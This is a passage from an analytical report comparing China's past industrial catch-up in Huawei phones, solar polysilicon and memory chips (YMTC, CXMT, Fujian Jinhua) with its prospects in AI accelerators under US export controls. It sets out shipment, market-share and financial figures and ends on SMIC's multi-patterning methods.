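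Even the redesigned stations had Taiwanese processors. Huawei could remove American parts within about a year because it could still buy from non-American suppliers. Its stockpile then let it delay the harder task of replacing TSMC.

### Phones: collapse and return

Huawei could not solve the same problem in phones by stockpiling, because every phone needed a processor and it shipped 240.6 million phones worldwide in 2019 and 189.0 million in 2020, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Return to Positive Growth in the Fourth Quarter* (2021). In 2021 it shipped only 35 million, a fall of 82%, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. About a quarter of that fall came from phones that no longer counted as Huawei's. Huawei had sold its Honor brand so that Honor could buy restricted parts again, and Honor shipped 39.8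 million phones that year.

The phones that Huawei did make contained more Chinese parts. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese components double to 60% in new Huawei smartphone* reports a teardown by Kashio's firm Fomalhaut of the Mate 40E, released in March 2021. Chinese parts made up 56.6% of the value of the phone's components, up from 30.0% in the Mate 30 of 2019. Nearly all of the increase came from replacing Samsung's display with one from the Chinese company BOE. TSMC had made the processor. The phone also contained six kinds of American chips, up from two, and these probably came from stock.

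Some of that stock lasted for years. In January 2024, Taipei Times (2024) reported that Huawei's newest laptop ran on a 5-nanometre chip that TSMC had made in 2020. The research firm TechInsights discovered this in a teardown, after speculation that SMIC had made the chip.

However, SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in the Mate 60, which Huawei released in August 2023, nearly three years after TSMC's last deliveries. TechCentral reported that TechInsights also found Chinese radio components in the phone, of kinds that the American companies Skyworks and Qorvo usually supply.

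Nikkei Asia's *Huawei boosts ratio of Chinese parts in new smartphones to 60%* describes later Fomalhaut teardowns, in which Chinese parts rose from 19% of component value in 2020 to 32% in 2023 and 57% in 2024. By 2024 and 2025 Huawei had also switched to Chinese memory, using CXMT for working memory and YMTC for storage, and its displays came from BOE. Kashio considered this close to complete domestic production, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% of component value that still came from abroad. The Chinese share did not rise between the 2024 and 2025 models, and TechInsights' *Huawei Pura 80 Teardown* also found a mixture of domestic and imported chips in another 2025 phone.

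Chinese parts passed half of the value in 2021 in one set of teardowns and in 2024 in the other, probably because Fomalhaut compared different models. A single expensive part such as a display can change that share by more than 20 percentage points. The domestic share of value is therefore a poor guide to whether a company can make its hardest component, which in a phone is the processor.

Huawei's smartphone sales in China recovered after 2023, but not to their former level. The market-research firms IDC and Canalys publish separate counts. IDC's 2020 figure comes from China Daily, and its 2025 figure comes from Jiemian's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*. Canalys's figures come from TelecomLead's *Huawei Jumps to 4th Position in China's smartphone market* and Gizchina's *China's smartphone market rebounded in 2024, shipping 285 million units*. The 2026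 figures come from the IDC releases *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China's Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026) and *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026).

| Period | Huawei phones shipped in China (millions) | Market share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, with Honor | 124.9 | 38.3% | IDC |
| 2022 | about 23 | 8% | Canalys |
| 2023 | 33.5 | 12% | Canalys |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 16% | Canalys |
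| 2025 | 46.7 | 16.4% | IDC |
| April to June 2026 | about 14.9 | 22.6% | IDC |
| July to September 2026 | about 12.2 | 21.1% | IDC |

Huawei led the Chinese smartphone market in 2025, though it sold no more phones than in 2024. Its 2024 share was 16.6% of 286.2 million phones, or about 47.5 million, according to IDC figures in TelecomLead's *IDC views on China smartphone purchasing trends*. It rose from second place because its rivals had similar market shares and Vivo, the previous leader, lost share.

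In two quarters of 2026, Huawei's phone shipments were 19% and 17% higher than in the same quarters of 2025. IDC attributes the first increase partly to Huawei holding its prices when memory became expensive, while most other Android phone makers raised theirs. At the pace of those two quarters, Huawei would still sell only about 54 million phones a year in China, less than half its 2020 total including Honor.

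### How far accelerators resemble telecom equipment

Accelerators are more like base stations than phones in that Huawei needs few enough of them for a stockpile to matter. Huawei had a domestic phone processor on sale in 2023, but its Ascend 910C still relied on TSMC dies two years later, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A domestic phone processor therefore doesn't prove that Huawei can make accelerators in volume. A phone processor is a single small die that works with ordinary memory, while an accelerator needs much more silicon and, for many uses, high-bandwidth memory.

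The switch makers of the 1990s did not face this problem because they could buy foreign chips. Liu and Dalum list joint laboratories that Huawei later ran with Texas Instruments, Motorola and Intel, among others. Chinese firms won their home market and a large part of the world market with low localisation depth, as shown by the American chips in Kashio's baseband unit almost thirty years after the HJD-04. Export controls rule out this route for accelerators, at least for parts that Huawei cannot stockpile or smuggle.

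Huawei's phones are a better match, since Huawei lost both its American parts and its foreign foundry. But for much of the time before the Mate 60, SMIC could still import many of the tools it needed, because broad American controls on chipmaking tools began only in October 2022. The Chinese chip industry as a whole also progressed much more slowly than Huawei's phones did. TechInsights, cited by Nikkei Asia, put China's self-sufficiency in semiconductors at 23.3% in 2023, up only 8.4 percentage points in ten years.

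Compatibility helped telecom firms too. An operator could put an HJD-04 in a village and keep a foreign switch in the nearest city. Huawei and ZTE also developed access equipment that let different makes of switch work together. A Huawei phone works on any network that follows the same standard. Accelerators have no such common interface. Programs written for CUDA need work before they run well on Ascend chips, and a developer usually trains a model on one make of chip. The closer telecom parallel may be GSM, which locked in operators and kept Chinese suppliers out for years. Huawei has also had to replace phone software. It launched its HarmonyOS operating system in 2019 but didn't release a version independent of Android until October 2024, according to Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2025).

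Telecom equipment makers had only a few customers to win over. In 2020, three state-owned operators bought the equipment for China's 5G networks, and they could accept a more expensive or less efficient product to serve a national goal. Chinese accelerator makers sell both to state-owned buyers and to private technology companies that compete with each other and with American developers. The government can press these companies to buy domestic chips, but inferior chips would hurt them more than inferior equipment would hurt a telephone monopoly.

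How long catching up takes depends most on how fast the leaders advance. Mu and Lee considered the development of telephone switches relatively predictable, and Wu's team could still compete in 1992 with a design that drew on a switch China had imported ten years earlier. Researchers disagree about how original the design was. Liu and Dalum call the episode "path-following", meaning that Chinese firms improved on an existing type of product, while Shan and Jolly class it as "leapfrogging". Either way, foreign manufacturers did not make the new switch obsolete before it found a market.

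Phone makers have had to keep up with technology that improves faster. Nikkei Asia compares the processor in Huawei's 2025 Pura 80 Pro to the one in Apple's 2019 iPhone 11, and an analyst at Omdia puts the gap at more than five years. Many Chinese buyers accept this because the phone has other attractions and an older processor still runs their apps. Developers of leading AI models can less easily accept older chips. If a Chinese chip only matched the H100 of 2022, its buyers would need more than three times as many chips as users of Nvidia's B300 for the same rated performance, and more electricity to run them.

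## Solar panels and polysilicon

China's share of world solar cell production rose from less than 1% in 2003 to around 60% in 2013, according to Shubbak (2019), *The Technological System of Production and Innovation*. A similar rise in AI accelerators would give Chinese firms most of world output within about ten years. But cells are among the easier parts of the solar industry to enter. Chinese firms took longer to replace foreign production machines and foreign polysilicon, the purified silicon in the cells.

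### Shares of world production by layer

Polysilicon producers turn impure silicon into a gas and deposit it as a solid that is more than 99.999% pure. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, grow it into ingots and saw the ingots into thin wafers. Cell makers add traces of other elements to the wafers so that light produces a current, then print on metal contacts. Panel makers wire the cells together and seal them behind glass.

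The 2007 figures below come from *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010), and those for 2010 and 2021 come from the International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022). The third set comes from Zhongtai Securities (2019), a Chinese broker, which took it from an industry roadmap without giving the year. The year was probably 2017, because the market-research firm Bernreuter Research gives the same polysilicon share for that year in *Polysilicon Imports into China Drop Sharply* (2021).

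| China's share of world production | 2007 | 2010 | About 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2.5% | 15–30% | 55% | about 80% |
| Ingots and wafers | under 5% | 80% | 87% | 97% |
| Cells | 27% | 60% | 69% | almost 80% |
| Panels | 27% | 50% | 71% | about 70% |

The wafer figures for 2010 and 2021 measure factory capacity, not output. The jump in wafers between 2007 and 2010 looks too large to be growth alone, so the sources probably counted differently. Even so, China was making about half of the world's cells and panels by 2010 but did not reach that share in polysilicon until 2016 or 2017. Its panel share then stopped rising, partly because Chinese companies built factories in Southeast Asia to avoid American tariffs.

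### How Chinese firms entered the industry

A company could start making cells or panels by buying a turnkey line, a complete set of machines that a supplier delivers ready to run, usually with staff training. De la Tour and colleagues, who interviewed ten Chinese solar companies, counted 26 turnkey suppliers for panels and 15 for cells in November 2009, but only one for ingots. *Innovation and technology transfer through global value chains* (Zhang and Gallagher, 2016) found that Chinese firms entered at the panel stage with technology they had acquired, then expanded into other stages. Joint ventures, which had been very useful to makers of telephone switches, mattered little in the solar industry's early years.

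Engineers who had studied or worked abroad supplied much of the experience. Shi Zhengrong founded Suntech, later the largest Chinese solar company, in 2001 after earning a doctorate at the University of New South Wales and working at an Australian solar firm. Ted Szpitalak, who had equipped the university's solar laboratories with mostly second-hand machines, was also key to Suntech's early success, according to *Revisiting the history books*. Suntech opened its first production line in 2002, with a capacity of 10 megawatts a year. At the three largest Chinese solar firms, 61% of board members had studied or worked abroad.

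Chinese firms also relied on foreign customers, exporting about 98% of the cells and panels they made in 2008. Germany, Spain and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. Gallagher (2018) contrasts this with the usual infant-industry approach of starting in a protected home market. Because they sold worldwide, Chinese firms could cut costs through production experience faster than foreign rivals did. Between January 2008 and January 2010, the price of Chinese panels sold in Germany fell by 48% and that of German panels by 33%, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Survey of Photovoltaic Industry and Policy in Germany and China* (2011). Part of the fall came from shrinking profit margins.

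Cheap labour and energy helped from the start, but the largest state support came when the industry was already big. The state-owned China Development Bank approved $31.35 billion in credit for leading solar companies between 2005 and 2013, most of it in 2010. According to Shubbak, the companies borrowed only 14% of this, about $4.4 billion. They used the money to expand, buy foreign companies and then survive a slump.

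That slump began when European governments cut subsidies while factories were still expanding. Panel prices fell by about 70% between late 2010 and late 2012, and the United States and the European Union then put duties on Chinese panels. The *China National Photovoltaic Status Report 2012* (IEA PVPS, 2013) reports that more than half of China's small and medium-sized panel makers had stopped production.

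The Chinese government responded by building a home market. It introduced a national guaranteed price for solar electricity in 2011, and in August 2012 it raised its installation target under the current five-year plan from 15 to 21 gigawatts. Annual installations rose from 0.5 gigawatts in 2010 to 3.5 in 2012 and 15.1 in 2015. The 2015 installations used about a third of the country's panel output, according to *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2015* (Lv, Xu and Wang, 2016). Home demand thus rescued an industry that had grown through exports, whereas Chinese accelerator makers have to rely on home demand much earlier in their development.

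### Polysilicon and the duties on imports

Polysilicon was harder to enter. The main production method, the Siemens process, had been public knowledge for decades, but making polysilicon cheaply requires precise control of the chemical reactions. American, German and Japanese companies made more than 80% of the world's supply in 2007 and mostly kept this know-how secret. A plant with an annual capacity of 1,000 tonnes cost about $140 million, compared with $25 million for a 100-megawatt panel factory. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* describes how Germany's solar boom from 2004 led to a severe shortage, so a lack of demand did not keep new producers out.

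China began a research effort in 2002, mostly with public money. By 2006–07 it accounted for 37% of the world's patented inventions in silicon production, but it produced only 2.5% of the world's silicon in 2007. De la Tour and colleagues caution that Chinese solar companies patented minor inventions to attract subsidies, and that Chinese applicants extended only 1% of their solar patents to other countries. The patent count therefore measured China's research effort but not how well its plants worked.

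The table below starts with an output of 80 tonnes in 2005, from Zhang's *2012 – A Hard Year for China's Polysilicon Industry* (2013). The 2011 figures come from Xu, Dou and colleagues' *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2011* (2012), and the 2012 figures come from IEA PVPS. The later import figures come from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon imports into China climbed to 114,000 tons in 2021*, PV Tech's *China's polysilicon imports declined 23% to 88,000MT in 2022* (2023) and Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Imports into China Drop to Level of 2011* (2024).

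| Year | Chinese output (tonnes) | Imports (tonnes) | Imports as share of supply | China's share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 | – | – | 0.5% |
| 2007 | 1,100 | – | over 95% | 2.5% |
| 2011 | 84,000 | 64,600 | 43% | – |
| 2012 | 71,000 | 82,700 | 54% | about 30% |
| 2015 | – | – | – | 38% |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 55% |
| 2020 | – | about 100,000 | – | 80% |
| 2021 | – | 114,000 | about 18% | about 80% |
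| 2022 | – | 88,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | – | about 65,000 | – | – |

The 18% for 2021 is an estimate. China had 97% of the world's wafer capacity but made only about 80% of the world's polysilicon, so Chinese wafer makers must have imported most of the rest.

Domestic output passed imports in 2011, six years after it stood at 80 tonnes. Imports were ahead again in 2012 because prices had collapsed and more than 80% of Chinese polysilicon producers had stopped production. The share of its polysilicon that China imported fell by about two thirds between 2012 and 2021, but the tonnage it imported rose because the industry had grown so much.

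China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an investigation into American and South Korean polysilicon in July 2012 and imposed provisional duties a year later. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice No. 5 of 2014* (2014) made them final. The rates were 53.3% to 57% for American companies and 2.4% to 48.7% for South Korean ones, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce: Final Review Investigation on Anti-Dumping Measures* (2025). China has since extended the duties twice, most recently in January 2026, according to Wang's *China extends anti-dumping duties policy for solar-grade polysilicon* (2026).

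At first the duties mostly helped other foreign suppliers. Germany's Wacker raised its share of the Chinese market from 25% in 2012 to almost 33% in 2013, according to PV Tech's *Wacker and OCI grabbing polysilicon market share in China*, and South Korea supplied half of China's imports in 2016. South Korean chipmakers also turned to other foreign suppliers when Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride in 2019. American polysilicon lost most of its remaining access to the Chinese market when China closed a loophole in 2015. One American producer, REC Silicon, formed a joint venture to make polysilicon in China and avoid the duties, according to PV Tech's *China doesn't need US polysilicon for solar industry*.

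In February 2020 the South Korean producers OCI and Hanwha announced that they would stop making solar-grade polysilicon in South Korea. Chinese duties do not explain this, because OCI, the largest South Korean producer, paid only 4.4% from November 2017, according to pv magazine's *China adjusts anti-dumping duties on polysilicon from South Korea* (2017). Chinese producers had expanded their capacity twice as fast as the rest of the world between 2010 and 2015, and prices had fallen by 70%. They also had very cheap electricity, which Bernreuter Research attributes to subsidised coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia.

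Electricity makes up more than 40% of the cost of polysilicon. The IEA estimates that producers in China paid about $75 per megawatt-hour, almost 30% less than the world average for industry. At about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the lower price saves them roughly $1.50 on a kilogram that costs perhaps $9 to make.

### Production machines

Foreign companies dominated solar manufacturing equipment for longer than they dominated panels. In 2008 the ten largest equipment makers, all in Germany, the United States, Switzerland or Japan, had almost 90% of world sales. A year later, when China was already the largest producer of cells, many Chinese firms sold individual machines but almost none could supply a complete production line. Most Chinese factories still relied on American and European equipment in September 2010, according to pv magazine's *More than just hardware* (2010).

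Chinese firms replaced some imported machines sooner than others. Xu and colleagues report that by 2011 these firms were making large numbers of crystal-growing furnaces and of the laminators that seal panels. But PV Tech's *Applied's Baccini tool upgrades enable China's CECEP to reach 18.3% cell efficiencies* describes a state-owned cell maker that still used printers from the American company Applied Materials in late 2013.

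By 2021 the ten largest equipment makers were all Chinese, with more than 45% of world sales. World sales don't measure import dependence directly, but most of the factories were in China, so foreign suppliers could hardly have lost so much market share without losing Chinese customers. Solar orders also drove much of the revenue growth at Chinese firms that made chip tools, according to the industry association SEMI.

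### How far accelerators resemble solar

The solar industry shows that Chinese companies can build factories quickly, keep investing through heavy losses and eventually make their own production equipment. This is a real precedent for expecting the same in AI chips, but much of the speed came from conditions that chipmakers do not have.

Solar companies ran foreign machines for a decade while Chinese suppliers learned to copy and improve them. They never needed anything like an EUV lithography machine, because they screen-print a cell's contacts. Among the tools that Chinese foundries use, lithography machines have the lowest rate of localisation, according to Yole Group, a consultancy.

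Solar cells also tolerate flaws. Because a cell is one large device, a small defect only slightly lowers its output, but a similar defect in a processor can break a circuit and ruin the die unless the designers have included spare circuits. According to IEA PVPS, the failure rates that Chinese laboratories recorded for solar panels and components fell from more than 50% in 2007 to 14% in 2011. China was already among the largest exporters in 2007, so its firms could sell huge volumes while still learning to make reliable products.

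Panels need no software comparable to CUDA, and a less efficient panel produces the same electricity, only less of it. A buyer who chooses 17% efficiency instead of 18% needs about 6% more panel area, and a modest discount can make up for that. Buyers of slower accelerators need more units too, but they must also link more of them together and adapt their programs.

Polysilicon is the part of the solar industry that most resembles accelerators, and HBM in particular. It is an upstream input, a few foreign companies guarded the know-how, and Chinese firms could not simply buy a working factory. A shortage can also hold back the whole industry. In 2021 the world had at least twice the wafer, cell and panel capacity it needed but too little polysilicon, whose price quadrupled to about $35 per kilogram.

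China took about 12 years to go from producing 80 tonnes of polysilicon to producing more than half of the world's output, and 15 years to reach 80%. Chinese accelerator makers start from a stronger position than polysilicon producers did in 2005, since SMIC already makes 7-nanometre processors. But polysilicon was easier in other respects. Wafer makers could keep importing it while domestic plants improved, the Siemens process changed slowly, and cheap electricity gave Chinese producers an advantage that matters much less in chipmaking. Chinese producers also succeeded mainly in solar-grade polysilicon. Chips need a much purer grade (pv magazine, *Polysilicon demand to rise 25% in 2014*, 2014), and in 2021 the United States and Japan still had significant capacity, mostly for that purer grade.

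The lag between panels and polysilicon may be a better guide for accelerators than the total number of years solar took. China made half the world's panels six or seven years before it made half the world's polysilicon, even though it could freely buy foreign machines. Chinese accelerators could likewise win most of the home market several years before their makers can do without foreign memory and tools.

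## Memory chips: one firm stopped and two that kept growing

Memory chips are the closest precedent for AI accelerators because the United States restricted the tools Chinese makers could buy, whereas solar companies and the switch makers of the 1990s could buy almost any foreign machine they needed. In 2018 the United States cut one Chinese memory maker off from American tools. In October 2022 it restricted tools for every Chinese factory that makes DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more.

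Unlike DRAM, flash memory keeps its data when the power goes off. Most flash is NAND, which stores files in phones, laptops and data centres. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together held more than 90% of the world DRAM market for many years, as 王 reports in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026).

### Samsung's nine years to the frontier

Samsung was once a follower itself. It committed to DRAM in 1983, licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron and bought its machines abroad. It had a working chip by the end of that year, though American and Japanese companies had been selling theirs for several years. Prices then collapsed, and Samsung lost money on memory until the late 1980s, when a US-Japan trade agreement helped raise prices. In 1992 it developed a 64-megabit chip ahead of its rivals and became the world's largest DRAM maker.

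Samsung therefore had a working product in less than a year and took the lead in about nine, and it could buy foreign designs and machines throughout. Even without export controls, a newcomer today has a harder start than Samsung did in the 1980s, when dozens of companies made DRAM. A single advanced DRAM factory can now cost more than $10 billion.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, planned to make DRAM with technology from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Micron accused both companies of stealing its trade secrets. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, arguing that its output could threaten the American companies that supply memory for military systems.

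Jinhua was still preparing its factory for production when the American toolmakers' engineers left. Toolmakers' engineers normally install a new line and adjust it until it produces good chips. UMC also suspended its work, and Jinhua could not begin mass production as planned. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in an American court in 2020. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after the listing had stopped it.

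CXMT, another Chinese DRAM company, broke ground on its first factory in 2017, while Jinhua was coming under American pressure. *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (2026) describes Jinhua's fate as a cautionary example for Chinese chip companies with global ambitions.

### YMTC and flash memory

YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan, started in 2016 and began volume production of 64-layer chips in 2019. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022. By then it had a working factory and was selling chips with well over 128 layers.

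Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they depend less on the finest lithography than processor makers do. The difficult steps are depositing the layers evenly and etching deep, narrow holes through them. YMTC makes the cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds the wafers together, a method it calls Xtacking. According to *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026), this has helped the company add layers with its existing machines.

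AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026) reports that YMTC has reached 267 layers. SK Hynix began mass production of 321-layer flash in November 2024, so YMTC is only slightly behind by this measure. YMTC has also turned to Chinese toolmakers for machines it can no longer freely import. Its sales figures cannot show how much of its growth came from those machines and how much from better use of its old ones.

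Those sales have grown quickly. YMTC's share of world NAND revenue rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% a year later. In the second quarter of 2026 it ranked third by shipments, ahead of Micron and Japan's Kioxia, but only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive products used in data centres. Its shipment share is uncertain. 권 puts it at 16.5%, while *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) puts it at 14% for the same quarter, though both figures come from the research firm Counterpoint.

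YMTC's profits are a poorer sign of industrial progress than its market share. Its parent company made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all earlier years combined, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). 황 reports that the parent's revenue was 47.0 billion yuan in that quarter and 63.2 billion in the whole of 2025. Revenue was therefore about three times the 2025 quarterly average, but YMTC's average selling price was 2.7 times its 2025 level, so the amount of memory it sold had grown by only about 9%.

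The parent's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 35.3% to 76.8%. The price increase accounts for nearly all of this too, since the cost per unit of memory fell by only about 2%. These are rough estimates because the parent has some other businesses, but they suggest that the company sold roughly the same output into a severe shortage. Its production lines were already running near full capacity, so it needs more or better machines to grow much further.

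YMTC's parent company plans to raise 33 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange and spend 20.8 billion of it on upgrading YMTC's production lines. *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC wants to be the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027. That looks ambitious, since 권 reports a long-term goal of a 20% share and Samsung already had 25% in the second quarter of 2026.

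### CXMT and ordinary DRAM

CXMT was also founded in 2016. It launched its first chip in September 2019, using the DDR4 standard for computer memory, about five years after DDR4 reached the market. It then skipped the second generation of its manufacturing process and moved to the third. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM often helped little with the next, which makes the skip less surprising.

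CXMT stopped making its own DDR4 chips in late 2024, and by mid-2025 it was mass-producing memory for the newer DDR5 standard, which had reached computers in 2021. It launched faster DDR5 chips in November 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). CXMT's lag by product generation had therefore fallen from five years to four at most. Its manufacturing lag may be longer, because a company can meet the same standard as its competitors while getting fewer chips from each wafer, and CXMT's competitors use EUV machines for some layers of their newest DRAM.

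The table shows how late CXMT began to make money. DealStreetAsia's *China's CXMT eyes $4.2b Shanghai listing to fund DRAM expansion* gives the losses for 2022 to 2024 and the 4% share. Caixin Global gives the revenue for 2023 and 2024, and the revenue for the second half of 2025 is based on the annual total in Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). 王 gives the 7.7% share and the 2026 revenue and profit, and Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) gives the 8% share. The other figures are CXMT's own or are calculated from them.

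| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Profit or loss for shareholders (billion yuan) | Share of world DRAM market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.3 | −8.3 | – |
| 2023 | 9.1 | −16.3 | – |
| 2024 | 24.2 | −7.1 | – |
| January to June 2025 | 15.4 | −2.3 | 4% (second quarter) |
| July to December 2025 | 46.4 | – | 7.7% (fourth quarter) |
| January to March 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 | 8% |

CXMT made its largest loss in 2023, even though it was growing rapidly. Its prices fell by 44% that year while its revenue rose slightly, so it must have sold nearly twice as much memory as in 2022. In 2024 its prices rose by 55% and its sales volume by roughly 70%. New factories also added heavy costs. Depreciation, the yearly charge for buildings and machines already bought, equalled about 60% of revenue in 2024.

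Then the AI boom created a worldwide shortage of memory chips. CXMT expected a net profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). That is about three times the losses it had accumulated by mid-2025.

The boom also contributed to CXMT's gain in market share. Yicai attributes the gain partly to CXMT's products and partly to foreign manufacturers moving production capacity to server memory and HBM, which left more of the consumer market open. Estimates of CXMT's share in the second quarter of 2026 differ. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) reports a 10% share of revenue, while *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026) cites Counterpoint's figure of 7%.

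World market share can set an upper limit on import substitution, though it does not measure it. China bought about a quarter of the world's DRAM in 2024. CXMT's revenue that year equalled about 13% of Chinese purchases, so even if it exported nothing, other suppliers had at least 87% of the Chinese market. If China still buys a quarter of the world's DRAM, a world share of 7% to 10% could cover between a quarter and two fifths of Chinese demand, so China would still need other suppliers for most of its DRAM ten years after CXMT's founding.

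Further growth may be slower. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects CXMT to expand from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 by 2027, but its share of the memory capacity shipped worldwide to rise only from about 9% to 11% by 2028, because its rivals are expanding too. Counterpoint considers a 15% market share the minimum for long-term survival. Taiwanese DRAM makers fell below that level in 2008, could not pay for their next factories and shrank to about 3% of the market. But this commercial threshold may matter less to CXMT, because the Chinese government wants the company for security reasons and its recent profits have given it far more money to invest than the Taiwanese makers had.

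### Why the controls had such different effects

The United States put both Jinhua and YMTC on its Entity List, and the main difference between them was timing. Jinhua lost its suppliers before it had a working production line. When YMTC was listed, it already had machines in place, engineers who knew how to run them and customers buying its products. The listing made it harder for YMTC to get spare parts and new American machines, but the company still had the machines it had already installed.

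CXMT kept more of its legal access to foreign tools. The October 2022 controls restricted its advanced production, but it could still buy many machines because it was not on the Entity List. It appears to have bought a great deal, since the book value of its buildings and equipment rose from 68 billion yuan at the end of 2022 to 172 billion in mid-2025, and more than 90% of the later figure was machinery. Some of these machines may have arrived before the controls, and some were Chinese. Even so, CXMT did most of its expanding after the controls took effect.

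That access depends on American politics. In June 2026 the US government held off on adding CXMT and more than 100 other organisations to the Entity List, according to Li (2026) in *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma*. An interagency committee had already approved CXMT's addition, Baptista reports in *Explainer-What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* That same month, the US Department of Defense designated CXMT a "Chinese Military Company", which is a separate measure from the Entity List.

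Intellectual property also separated CXMT from Jinhua. CXMT licensed DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer, which gave it a lawful starting point. By mid-2025 it held 3,116 patents in China and 2,473 abroad. The foreign patents are a better sign than those of early Chinese solar companies, which almost never extended their patents to other countries. However, Tom's Hardware reports that South Korean prosecutors have indicted former Samsung employees over the alleged leak of DRAM manufacturing technology to CXMT.

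All three firms had state money, so it cannot explain why Jinhua failed and the others grew. It does help explain how CXMT survived losses of almost 32 billion yuan in three years. Baptista reports that state-owned shareholders, including a national fund for the chip industry, held 36.29% of CXMT before its stock-market listing in July 2026. According to 황, the listing raised up to 66.6 billion yuan. About a week later, investors valued the company at about $545 billion, according to Chen, compared with roughly $80 billion at the offer price. CXMT is unlikely to run short of money soon, but it cannot use that money to buy EUV machines.

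Both surviving companies sell products that fit into almost any device. Industry standards fix how a DDR5 chip communicates with a processor, so a computer maker can replace a Samsung chip with one from CXMT after testing it, without rewriting software. Buyers of AI accelerators, by contrast, have to adapt their programs before they can switch. CXMT's chips reach companies including Alibaba, Tencent, Lenovo and Xiaomi, and Apple has considered them.

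### From a working chip to a competitive one

The dates below show how far apart the stages can be.

| Stage | Samsung, DRAM | YMTC, flash | CXMT, DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1983 | 2016 | 2016 |
| First product in production | 1984 | 2019 | 2019 |
| About a tenth of world revenue | – | 2025 | 2026, by the higher count |
| Profit | late 1980s | 2025 or earlier | by early 2026 |
| Technological frontier | 1992 | close in 2026 | not yet |

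YMTC and CXMT each took three years to make a first product and then six or seven more to reach about a tenth of the world market. China's dependence on imports had barely changed in 2019, even though it had a working memory chip, so a first product alone is not enough to show successful substitution.

It is harder to tell when a producer's costs become competitive, because high prices can make even an inefficient producer profitable. Caixin Global gives CXMT's gross margin as 13% in 2025, compared with 37.7% at Micron, which also sells only memory and storage. If both companies had sold identical products at identical prices, CXMT's production costs would have been about 40% higher. Part of that gap comes from Micron's sales of more profitable products such as HBM, and part from depreciation on CXMT's new factories. CXMT's margins after a fall in memory prices would be a better test of its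 costs than its 2026 profits.

YMTC has won a larger share of its market than CXMT, even though only YMTC is on the Entity List. A likely reason is that flash makers can add layers without finer lithography, while DRAM makers still have to shrink their cells. Two companies are too few to prove this, and the flash market was less concentrated to begin with. If this explanation is right, the type of machine a product needs matters more than the severity of the legal restriction. That would be bad for makers of logic dies, who depend on lithography even more than DRAM makers do. Counterpoint Research suggests that the controls could instead help CXMT overtake its rivals by pushing it towards new designs, such as vertical transistors, that its rivals have reasons to delay. CXMT has yet to prove such designs in mass production.

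SMIC resembles YMTC more than Jinhua, because it had working factories before the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020. It is therefore unlikely to halt suddenly as Jinhua did, and more likely to grow slowly with ageing foreign machines and new Chinese ones. If Chinese accelerators take as long to reach a tenth of the world market after SMIC's 7-nanometre phone processor of 2023 as CXMT's DRAM took after its first product, they will reach that share in about 2030. This is only a rough estimate, because CXMT had easier access to tools and needed no new software, though SMIC had far more manufacturing experience in 2023 than CXMT had in 2019. Accelerators also need HBM, and Epoch AI found that CXMT's HBM output was still very limited in early 2026, although the company was already making low-power DRAM in volume.

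## Factory evidence: process nodes, yields and chipmaking tools

SMIC has made 7-nanometre phone processors for Huawei since 2023, so it can print advanced logic dies. Its output of working dies depends on how many wafers (the silicon discs that hold the dies) it can process at 7 nanometres or below, and on how many dies on each wafer work. SMIC publishes neither number. Outside estimates come from teardowns, supply-chain models and anonymous sources, and the wafer estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

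### Printing fine lines with older machines

In one exposure, a DUV machine can print parallel lines at a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of down to about 80 nanometres. SMIC gets past this limit with self-aligned double patterning. Engineers print lines at twice the pitch they want, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and etch the original line away. The two remaining films are a template for two finer lines. Doing this twice gives four lines for each one printed.

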